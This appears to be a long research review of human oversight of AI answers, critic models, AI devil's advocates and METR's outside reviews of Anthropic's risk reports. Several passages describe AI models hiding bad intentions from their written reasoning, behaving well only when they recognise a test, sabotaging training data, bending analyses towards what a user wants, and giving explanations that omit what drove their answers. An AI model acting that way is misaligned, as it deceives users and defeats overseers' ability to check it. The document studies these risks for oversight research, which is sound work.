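The arguments made people warier. Over the course of a question, people who had read them multiplied their odds that the AI's answer was right by about 2.9 on average, compared with about 5 for people who had not. Those who had read the arguments were also right more often when the AI was wrong, and no less often when it was right. This is the most promising result in the study, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, so it needs to be replicated.

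However, the people who read the arguments had worse Brier scores (0.376 versus 0.329, where lower is better). Wariness can worsen the score without changing anyone's answers, because the Brier score also penalises underconfidence.

Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI had been wrong. The researchers read those 72 conversations and found that in 20, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it, so the person only had to believe it. In 40, the person drew out contradictions or worked out the answer by probing the model in different ways. Most of the remaining 12 were slips or guesses. Looking for contradictions is a sensible tactic against an inconsistent model, but it would fail against one that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

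### Confidence that rose with research

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, gave them more time and let them check facts. Over several weeks, each person worked through 48 questions, 36 of which GPT-4 had answered correctly. For each question, they read GPT-4's written answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI.

Half of them also received guidance from the same model, which consisted of six questions to look into. One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in one word, and the guidance was to look up both words.

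| Accuracy | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% |
| Everyone | 73% | 74% |

The guidance did not help, and in the first wave it seems to have done slight harm (p = .027). The harm disappeared in the second wave, possibly because the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and let people stop early once they felt sure. Experts who reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions the AI had got wrong judged that only 28 of its 72 suggestions would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

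Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong and even when they were paid for accuracy. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, saying that people who expected the AI to be right took any support for its claims as support for its conclusion. But the AI may have got those questions wrong because the available information was misleading, and the same information could have led an unbiased reader toward the same wrong answer. Separating the two explanations would require having similar people research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer.

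Ten people, not randomly assigned, worked without seeing the AI's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have moved everyone's score towards the AI's, which would help the weakest participants and hold back the best. The evidence for this is weak because only ten people worked without the answers.

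### A second look at an earlier success

An earlier experiment had been more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable AI model while answering four-choice questions. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams, and others were about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

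| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |

People working with the AI clearly beat both people alone and the AI alone, but the results cover only four people per task. The researchers had dropped one person from each group for doing far better than the others without help.

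Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that on exam questions, people who sent the AI more messages were less likely to be right. Correct answers followed an average of 4.5 messages and wrong ones 5.6, and a second dataset had the same pattern. This suggests that people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the AI on the rest.

A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could take them. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57% on four-choice questions, as these people did alone. If she instead copies an AI that is right 57% of the time whenever she doesn't know, she scores:

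0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%

That is what people scored with the AI, even though the calculation assumes that nobody catches a mistake by examining the AI's reasoning. The close match is partly luck, because the AI was probably weaker on questions that people also found hard. The evidence from the conversations is also only a correlation, since harder questions lead to longer conversations.

The strategy explains the story questions less well. The same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 77%, and the length of the conversation was unrelated to accuracy. People could ask the AI for a quotation and find it in the story, so they may have actually been checking its claims.

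If people's own knowledge produced most of the gain on exam questions, the gain will shrink as AI systems acquire that knowledge. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects unfamiliar to most participants.

### When checking beats deference

We can work out how good a check has to be. Let p be the probability that the AI is right on a two-choice question. Someone who always defers scores p. Someone who checks gains the wrong answers she catches and loses the right answers she rejects:

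accuracy = p × (1 − share of right answers rejected) + (1 − p) × share of wrong answers caught

This is higher than p only if:

share of wrong answers caught ÷ share of right answers rejected > p ÷ (1 − p)

| AI is right | Ratio needed to beat deference |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The required ratio climbs steeply because a better AI gives people fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to reject by mistake.

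In the first experiment, participants caught 72 of 192 wrong answers, or 38%. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must have rejected about 103 of the 576 right answers, or 18%. They were therefore about 2.1 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and that ratio had to be 3 to match the accuracy of accepting every answer. If reading the arguments didn't make people reject more right answers, the ratio was roughly 2.5 for people who read them and 1.7 for people who didn't. The arguments would then have closed more than half of the gap between 1.7 and 3.

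The same people could look like good or bad overseers depending on how accurate the AI is. If the rates at which they caught wrong answers and rejected right ones stayed the same, they would score 60% with an AI that was right half the time, ten points better than if they had accepted every answer. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would score 80%, fifteen points worse than if they had accepted every answer. In practice they would probably trust the more accurate AI more, which would reduce both rates.

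### Scepticism and discernment

People can catch more wrong answers by demanding better grounds before accepting any answer (scepticism) or by getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discernment). Scepticism alone helps little when the AI is usually right. Someone who rejects a fifth of all answers at random rejects wrong answers at the same rate as right ones, a ratio of 1. If the AI is right more than half the time, that person will on average make more errors than someone who accepts every answer.

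Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how well people detect something, separates the two. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI work. In that setting, discernment is:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers caught) − z(share of right answers rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A person who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a d′ of 0. Participants in the first experiment had a d′ of about 0.6. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, the table shows what would happen if their scepticism or discernment changed.

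| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment (d′ = 0.6) | 38% | 18% | 2.1 | 71% |
| More sceptical, same d′ | 53% | 30% | 1.8 | 66% |
| Less sceptical, same d′ | 15% | 5% | 3.0 | 75% |
| More discerning (d′ = 1.5) | 72% | 18% | 4.0 | 80% |

At a d′ of 0.6, no level of scepticism raises accuracy above about 75.3%, a gain hardly worth the effort of checking. Only better discernment produces a real gain. In the second experiment, the guidance seems to have reduced discernment, since people who received it moved less towards the AI's answer when it was right and just as far when it was wrong.

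An interface can also change how much evidence people require without anyone noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of words contained a given theme. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor discernment differed significantly between the conditions, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as people with no AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the same distinction between performance and standards of evidence for AI models that act as overseers.

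Making people more sceptical of an AI is sometimes the wrong fix. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with the AI, they accepted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. They were right in about 52% of disagreements, and would have been right in about 62% if they had always accepted the AI's advice. These people had often formed their own view first, and confirmation bias can lead people to stick with their own first answer as easily as with the AI's.

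### Newer models and other kinds of help

Both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments used models from 2023. Newer models probably contradict themselves less, which would weaken the tactic that worked best. They are also right more often, which raises the ratio that people need. The closest newer experiments were not exact replications, but they also showed people several possible answers from an AI.

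Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with an explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17 points when the model was right but by only 5 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

The results of Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, were worse. They collected judgements from 416 people on tasks related to AI safety, such as deciding whether an AI's plan was dangerous, and took the most common answer among three people. Without help, these panels were right on 37% of the items that the AI got wrong. When panel members saw up to three candidate answers from the AI in random order, the figure fell to 21%. Their accuracy rose by 7 points on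 items the AI got right, so the overall change was small (from 62.5% to 61.7%). The researchers did not treat this as a randomised comparison, but it is a reason not to rely on the encouraging result from the first experiment.

The results may conflict because Recchia and colleagues gave people a case for each of only two answers, so one argument always supported the right answer, while a list of candidates may leave it out. People may also ignore the right answer when it is on the list. On two of Shi and colleagues' tasks, when the AI's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time.

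Other kinds of help have worked better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people checking facts relied too much on an AI that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people reviewing court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and did better than the assistant alone on most of the legal requirements they checked. Reviewers may do better when they can compare an answer with the evidence than when they have to judge how convincing the answer sounds.

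Another option is to have people answer before they see the AI's view. Berger and colleagues tested a rule in which one person and the AI judge a case separately, and a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 points overall. But the gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person agreed with the AI more than half the time.

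### When a missed error costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In safety work they rarely are, since approving a dangerous plan may be disastrous while questioning a safe one may waste only an hour. If the two mistakes have different costs, checking beats deference when:

share of wrong answers caught ÷ share of right answers rejected > p ÷ (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error)

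Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 answers, and a missed error is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The required ratio then falls from 19 to 0.95. The table compares three policies, using the first experiment's rates for the people who check.

| Policy | Missed errors | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50 | 0 | 95% | 1,000 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 950 | 5% | 950 |
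| Check each answer | 31 | 170 | 80% | 790 |

Checking is much less accurate than deference here, but it is the policy that does the least harm overall. Scepticism can also be useful in this situation, because catching more errors justifies the extra false alarms. But if missed errors are harmful enough, rejecting every answer does less harm than checking, and an organisation should then stop using the AI for that task unless it can find more discerning reviewers.

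An improvement in accuracy can therefore hide a loss of safety. In Shi and colleagues' study, panels without help recognised 89.7% of one set of detailed unsafe plans. With the two kinds of AI help tested, they recognised 81.2% and 84.9%, but became more accurate on the safe plans.

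## AI models as critics and devil's advocates

A critic model points out what is wrong with an answer and leaves the decision to someone else. People notice more flaws when they read its critiques. It is less clear that they make better final decisions, because they also tend to believe incorrect critiques.

### How developers train a critic

McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to review computer code. The method was roughly as follows:

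1. Human reviewers insert a mistake into an answer and write down what it is.
2. The model writes several critiques of the altered answer.
3. People rate the critiques. They look at whether each one catches the inserted mistake, invents problems or complains about trivia.
4. A second model learns to predict these ratings, and training adjusts the critic to score higher.

Inserting mistakes deliberately lets raters know which ones the critic should find, but a critic that is good at finding inserted mistakes may be worse at finding those AI models make on their own. The trained critic can provide feedback for training other models, or a person can use its critique to decide whether to accept an answer.

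### Effects on people's final decisions

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most informative recent experiments on such help. Their assistant checked single sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, and quoted evidence. It then gave a critique that explained which claims held up and ended in a verdict with a level of confidence.

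Over 1,918 sentences, the assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident and was right only 60.5% of the time. People could more easily do better than deferring to the assistant on these sentences, because they had to reject its wrong verdicts only about 1.5 times as often as its right ones, compared with seven times on the full set.

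Separate groups of people saw different parts of the assistant's output.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus explanation and verdict | about 86% | significantly lower than with no help |

Only one of the nine kinds of help, search results with quoted evidence, improved overall accuracy, by about four points (p = .023). The explanation and verdict helped most when they were right, but did enough harm when wrong to cancel the benefit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation might simply defer to the AI every time.

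By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the assistant's confidence, made them less accurate (p = .004).

Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the assistant judged the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people with the evidence decided the rest. The assistant alone scored 87.7%, and the same division with unaided people scored 89.3%. But the people with the evidence rated later, when some of them had already practised, and unaided people reached 90.3% in the last round. Practice may therefore explain some of the two-point gain from the evidence.

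*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests the idea that judging a critique is easier than judging the original answer, and that judging a critique of the critique is easier still. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, a small AI model was right 46.1% of the time. People who critiqued its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who critiqued those critiques were right 56.3% of the time. On an English test with a larger model, the average time per task fell from 22 minutes when people answered for themselves to 15 minutes at the highest level of critique. In the mathematics test, people did better than they would have by accepting the model's answers, but this is an easy baseline because the model was wrong more than half the time. The second level of critique improved accuracy by only about three percentage points over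 the first.

When several people read the same critique, they may make the same mistakes. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial with one paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The original reviewers had rated the submission 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who worked from a single AI critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper raises the possibility of anchoring, in which people's judgements stay close to the first opinion they see. If so, averaging the four ratings would help less than averaging independent ones. The AI also found no faults when it reviewed its own critique, although it flagged several in critiques written by people. Because the trial used only one submission, it can't show how common either effect is.

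### Catching more flaws and inventing more

Earlier research mostly measured how many flaws people found. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained a model on human-written critiques of summaries. People who read the model's critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that the summaries' writers had planted to mislead them. But finding more flaws does not necessarily lead to a better verdict on the summary as a whole.

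McAleese and colleagues found that their critic caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also reported nonexistent bugs that could mislead a reviewer. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. As Jain and colleagues summarise the result, the critic outperformed individual people, but adding a person did not improve on the critic's performance.

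A critic that reports more suspected problems will usually catch more real ones but also raise more false alarms. For example, two hypothetical critics might each review the same 100 pieces of code, 20 of which contain a serious bug.

| | Cautious critic | Eager critic |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs caught, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Bugs invented in the 80 sound pieces | 4 | 32 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 71% | 33% |
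| Errors if the reviewer believes every warning | 14 | 36 |
| Errors if the reviewer dismisses 90% of invented bugs | 10.4 | 7.2 |

The eager critic is better if the reviewer can dismiss most of its false warnings, at least 79% in this example, without dismissing any real ones. It is also better if a missed bug does more than about 4.7 times as much harm as a false alarm, even if the reviewer believes every warning.

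Small complaints, unlike invented flaws, may be correct. But even a correct remark about an unclear variable name takes time to read and may distract the reviewer from a serious bug. A count of correct criticisms would overrate a critic that makes many such remarks.

### AI devil's advocates in human groups

Human devil's advocates have generally been less effective than people who really disagree. The role can also make them unpopular, which is less of a problem for an AI model because it has no standing in the group to lose.

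*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested such a devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and received a recommendation from a separate AI system, RiskComp. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few previous crimes. RiskComp was right in 37.5% of cases involving such defendants and 62.5% of other cases.

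Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, the language model GPT-3.5 argued against either RiskComp's recommendation or the group's majority view. It either asked three critical questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

Only the version that challenged RiskComp throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly six or seven percentage points. Because each case had two possible answers, greater accuracy is equivalent to better reliance on RiskComp, which means following it more when it was right or less when it was wrong. The result is fragile (p = .047). If none of the four versions had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one appearing significant would still be nearly one in five.

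The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of cases RiskComp had been trained on, not from those where its advice was worst. Arguing against the majority had no clear effect. The groups that made the most accurate decisions rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so an organisation that judged the tool by user satisfaction might discard the most useful version.

A larger recent experiment found a much bigger gain in accuracy, though the devil's advocate may not have caused it. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three job candidates in a hidden-profile task. GPT-5 followed the chat in 92 of the groups, writing to everyone at once in 46 and to each member privately in the other 46. It could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members to speak, or argue for an alternative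 when the group seemed to agree too soon. It did not know the candidates' ratings.

| | No AI | AI writes to members privately | AI writes to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Private facts shared about the best candidate, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The difference in correct decisions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .009 for the two AI conditions combined). But nearly every participant in the AI conditions received a summary, and most also received a devil's advocate message, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some evidence suggests that the devil's advocate messages were not the main cause. Groups with AI help sent about 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate and were much more likely to vote unanimously, whereas a devil's advocate is supposed to delay agreement. A group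 counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so if two members were already right, getting the third to agree would have raised the score.

The task was also easier than many hidden-profile tasks because each member's information pointed to a different candidate. The groups therefore began with real disagreement, which assigned advocates are meant to supply when a group lacks it.

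In the third experiment, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), each of 24 groups had three "senior" members and one "junior" who preferred a different option. When an AI model raised its own counterarguments, the juniors were more satisfied with the discussion, but the final decisions remained largely the same. The tasks had no correct answer, so the study could not measure accuracy.

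In another condition, juniors could send their objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The researchers expected the anonymity to protect juniors. Instead, juniors felt less safe than with no AI (an average rating of 3.17 compared with 4.25) and less able to influence the group. Although the objections were authentic dissent, some seniors said they had given them little weight because they thought an AI had written them. Nemeth and colleagues similarly found that a person's sincere argument had less effect because an experimenter had assigned it.

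### Models that use the analysts' techniques

Structured analytic techniques can also serve as instructions for an AI model. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Before the Action* on 988 cases from six fields. Each case contained facts from a research paper, a financial filing or an accident report, with the conclusions removed. Fifteen AI models had to propose hypotheses worth investigating.

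Each model wrote hypotheses in a single pass and, separately, by choosing from 12 procedures and passing the results of each on to the next. The procedures included ACH, an assumptions check, brainstorming, devil's advocacy and a premortem, in which the model assumes its leading hypothesis is wrong and works out why. A separate AI model then compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings like those used in chess.

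The effect on individual models ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of 58 for Claude Opus 4.6. Across all 15 models, the average change was almost exactly zero, but averaging the published ratings by field shows a pattern that the overall average hides.

| Field | Average change with techniques | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical science | −34 | 2 of 15 |
| Machine learning | −17 | 5 of 15 |
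| Social science | −25 | 4 of 15 |
| Financial analysis | +24 | 11 of 15 |
| IT failures | +13 | 10 of 15 |
| Accident investigation | +38 | 12 of 15 |

The techniques lowered ratings in the three scientific fields and raised them in the three investigative ones, which are closer to intelligence work. The answer format may explain much of this difference. Models had to submit a single hypothesis in the scientific fields but could submit several in the investigative ones, where the judge also assessed the breadth and variety of the hypotheses. Techniques for generating and comparing alternatives are more useful when the final answer can include those alternatives. The changes in ratings are modest compared with the gap of more than 360 points between the best and worst models working in a single pass.

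Zhong and colleagues don't report separate results for ACH or any other technique. Such results would be hard to interpret, because the models chose which techniques to use and may have chosen different ones for harder cases. The judge assessed whether hypotheses were well grounded, insightful and useful, not whether they were true. Human experts in three of the fields ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judge did, which supports using the ratings as a measure of how good an analysis looks to a specialist. The benchmark can't settle whether ACH leads AI models to more accurate conclusions.

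### Pressure towards a conclusion

Devil's advocates and critics both receive instructions about what to look for. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested 14 models and found that such instructions can change how a model reads the evidence. They created hospital price data in which a merger raised prices by a known amount, about 4.2% on average by the end of the period. They asked the models to determine the effect, to show that prices had risen, or to show that prices had not risen. The data were the same each time, and most models analysed them 30 times with each wording.

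To measure how far a model gave way, the researchers compared its estimates under neutral wording with those it gave when the user wanted to show no rise:

share of the estimate given up = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) ÷ neutral estimate

A model that estimates a 2% rise under neutral wording and 0.5% under pressure has lowered its estimate by 75%. The models that were most accurate under neutral wording, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, often lowered their estimates by the largest percentage. The pattern also appeared when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops.

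The measure may exaggerate this relationship, because a model that misses the effect under every wording changes its answers little and so appears steady. A request to "show" something can reasonably mean "make the best case for it", as lawyers do for their clients. Even if the model reads the request that way, a reader who takes the result as a neutral analysis will be misled. These models were from 2025 and earlier, and developers could train later ones to resist such pressure.

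Asking a model to find the flaws in a plan indicates which conclusion the user wants, so the model may report flaws that it would not have reported if asked whether the plan was sound. One simple check is to give three separate copies of the model the same evidence, then ask one to assess the plan neutrally, one to defend it and one to attack it. If the assessment changes with the request, it does not depend on the evidence alone.

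### What a model's matrix shows

An ACH matrix written by an AI model may present an answer the model would have given anyway, rather than record how the model reached it. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, demonstrated this problem with ordinary step-by-step explanations. They gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

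Such an influence can be hard to detect in a matrix because a matrix contains many small judgements. In the illustration based on the British trial, three tribes tied at −7. A model already biased towards the Acanda could put them first by softening one of the 48 ratings by one point, and each rating would still look reasonable. An influence can also be hidden in the choice of method. Allen and Peterson found that pressure sometimes changed the models' statistical methods as well as their estimates, so the written analysis could be internally consistent and still be shaped by what the user wanted.

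Models also fail in the opposite way, by producing a good analysis and then not using it. Zhong and colleagues inspected some of the models' intermediate work and found cases where a model had developed several plausible hypotheses but submitted only a narrow selection. They saw this especially when models used the structured techniques, though they did not count how often it happened. Some of the British analysts who used ACH also departed from their own matrix.

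Researchers could test whether a matrix affects a model's answer by reversing the ratings on the most important row, giving the matrix back to the model and asking for a conclusion. If the conclusion stays the same, the model is probably not relying on that row. If it changes, the model can use the matrix, but this doesn't prove that it filled in the original ratings honestly.

A matrix can be useful even if it does not show how the model reached its answer. A reviewer can still test whether the argument is sound by comparing each rating with the source, checking that the totals support the conclusion and asking what evidence is missing. Noticing a row that the model left out is harder, because nothing in the matrix points to it.

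*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with software that breaks an argument into its claim, the evidence, the assumption connecting them, and possible exceptions. Each part extracted from a document links back to its source. The AI model can propose changes, but only a person can add them to the argument. Four experts from different professions tried the system, and the researchers concluded that it made arguments easier to inspect and revise, but they did not test whether it led to better decisions. The experts also wanted to separate a piece of evidence's role in an argument from its weight, which depends on things like its credibility and age.

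## Outside review of AI developers' safety reports

A critic can also examine an AI company's whole argument that its models are safe enough to use. The best-documented cases involve Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR has found errors in Anthropic's reports, and Anthropic has corrected some of them. But Anthropic decides much of what METR can see and publish, and nobody knows how many errors METR has missed.

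A review usually goes through these steps:

1. The company drafts a risk report that sets out its evidence and says how large it thinks a risk is.
2. An internal team, an outside team or both read a version without redactions and ask for more evidence.
3. The reviewers list errors and disagreements, and the company revises the report.
4. The company reads the critique before publication. Depending on the agreement, it may remove confidential details, edit the text or block it.
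5. The company or the reviewers publish what remains.

### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to making a full safety argument for future models that pass a certain level of capability. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice run for this. It defines sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and concludes that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. An internal team and METR reviewed the report. Anthropic let both read the passages it planned to redact and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

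METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) classifies issues with the report as "minor" if they are very unlikely to change its main conclusion, "significant" if they cast real doubt on a particular claim, and "critical" if they probably affect the main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical issues. The drop is not an exact count of corrections, because some issues in the published version were new.

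Two of the three significant disagreements concerned whether Opus 4 could be hiding bad intentions. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning during complex tasks. METR replied that concealing a goal might not be complex, since a model could simply learn never to write about it. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident in ruling out that Opus 4 had behaved well only because it recognised a test. The third disagreement was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of later models, so readers could not tell whether the model was capable of them.

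Some of the minor issues would be familiar to ACH users. Anthropic had counted the fact that Opus 4 was easy to trick into breaking its rules as evidence that the model was bad at complex tasks. METR considered this very weak evidence, because a very capable model might be just as easy to trick. In ACH terms, it had little diagnosticity. METR also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical to its conclusion, as Heuer's sixth step requires.

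The most useful correction came from a questionnaire in which METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not taught the model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Bowman and colleagues add that the exercise supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models.

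METR could do little to check the other answers. It wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's responses. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

In both reviews, the reviewers agreed with Bowman and colleagues' estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments for that estimate. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism, and thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements.

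### A conclusion without adequate evidence

METR was harsher about part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

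METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned since, including from its own tests. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have passed this report.

METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers can see what was wrong before those changes. They cannot do this for the pilot, because METR published only the issues that remained at the end.

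### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

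The public wording left out the company's own doubts and so understated how far the acceleration might have gone, though it was not necessarily false, since 1.97 is less than 2. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission, which is a good argument for showing outsiders a company's private documents.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, about twelve weeks after the report, which is a long delay if models are improving quickly.

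On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work may have had some influence, but in giving this reason Anthropic did not concede METR's point about the July models.

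### An assessment with most of its key evidence removed

METR also measured the acceleration itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the measurement. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

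The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table compares how fast models have improved since October 2025 with how fast they improved from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
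| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI alone has raised it by a factor of roughly 1.8:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

This assessment therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's August wording was false. The case that the wording was misleading rests on the private report.

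The public figures are compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling, so METR's judgement depends heavily on evidence readers cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

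METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might have read the same data differently. Brinsa notes that METR's team was not unanimous, and quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions also covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

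### Who may publish, redact or delay

Anthropic's rights over METR's work have varied. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could edit the summary, which METR then approved (METR, 2026). METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have blocked it. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report and describes itself as relatively lightweight.

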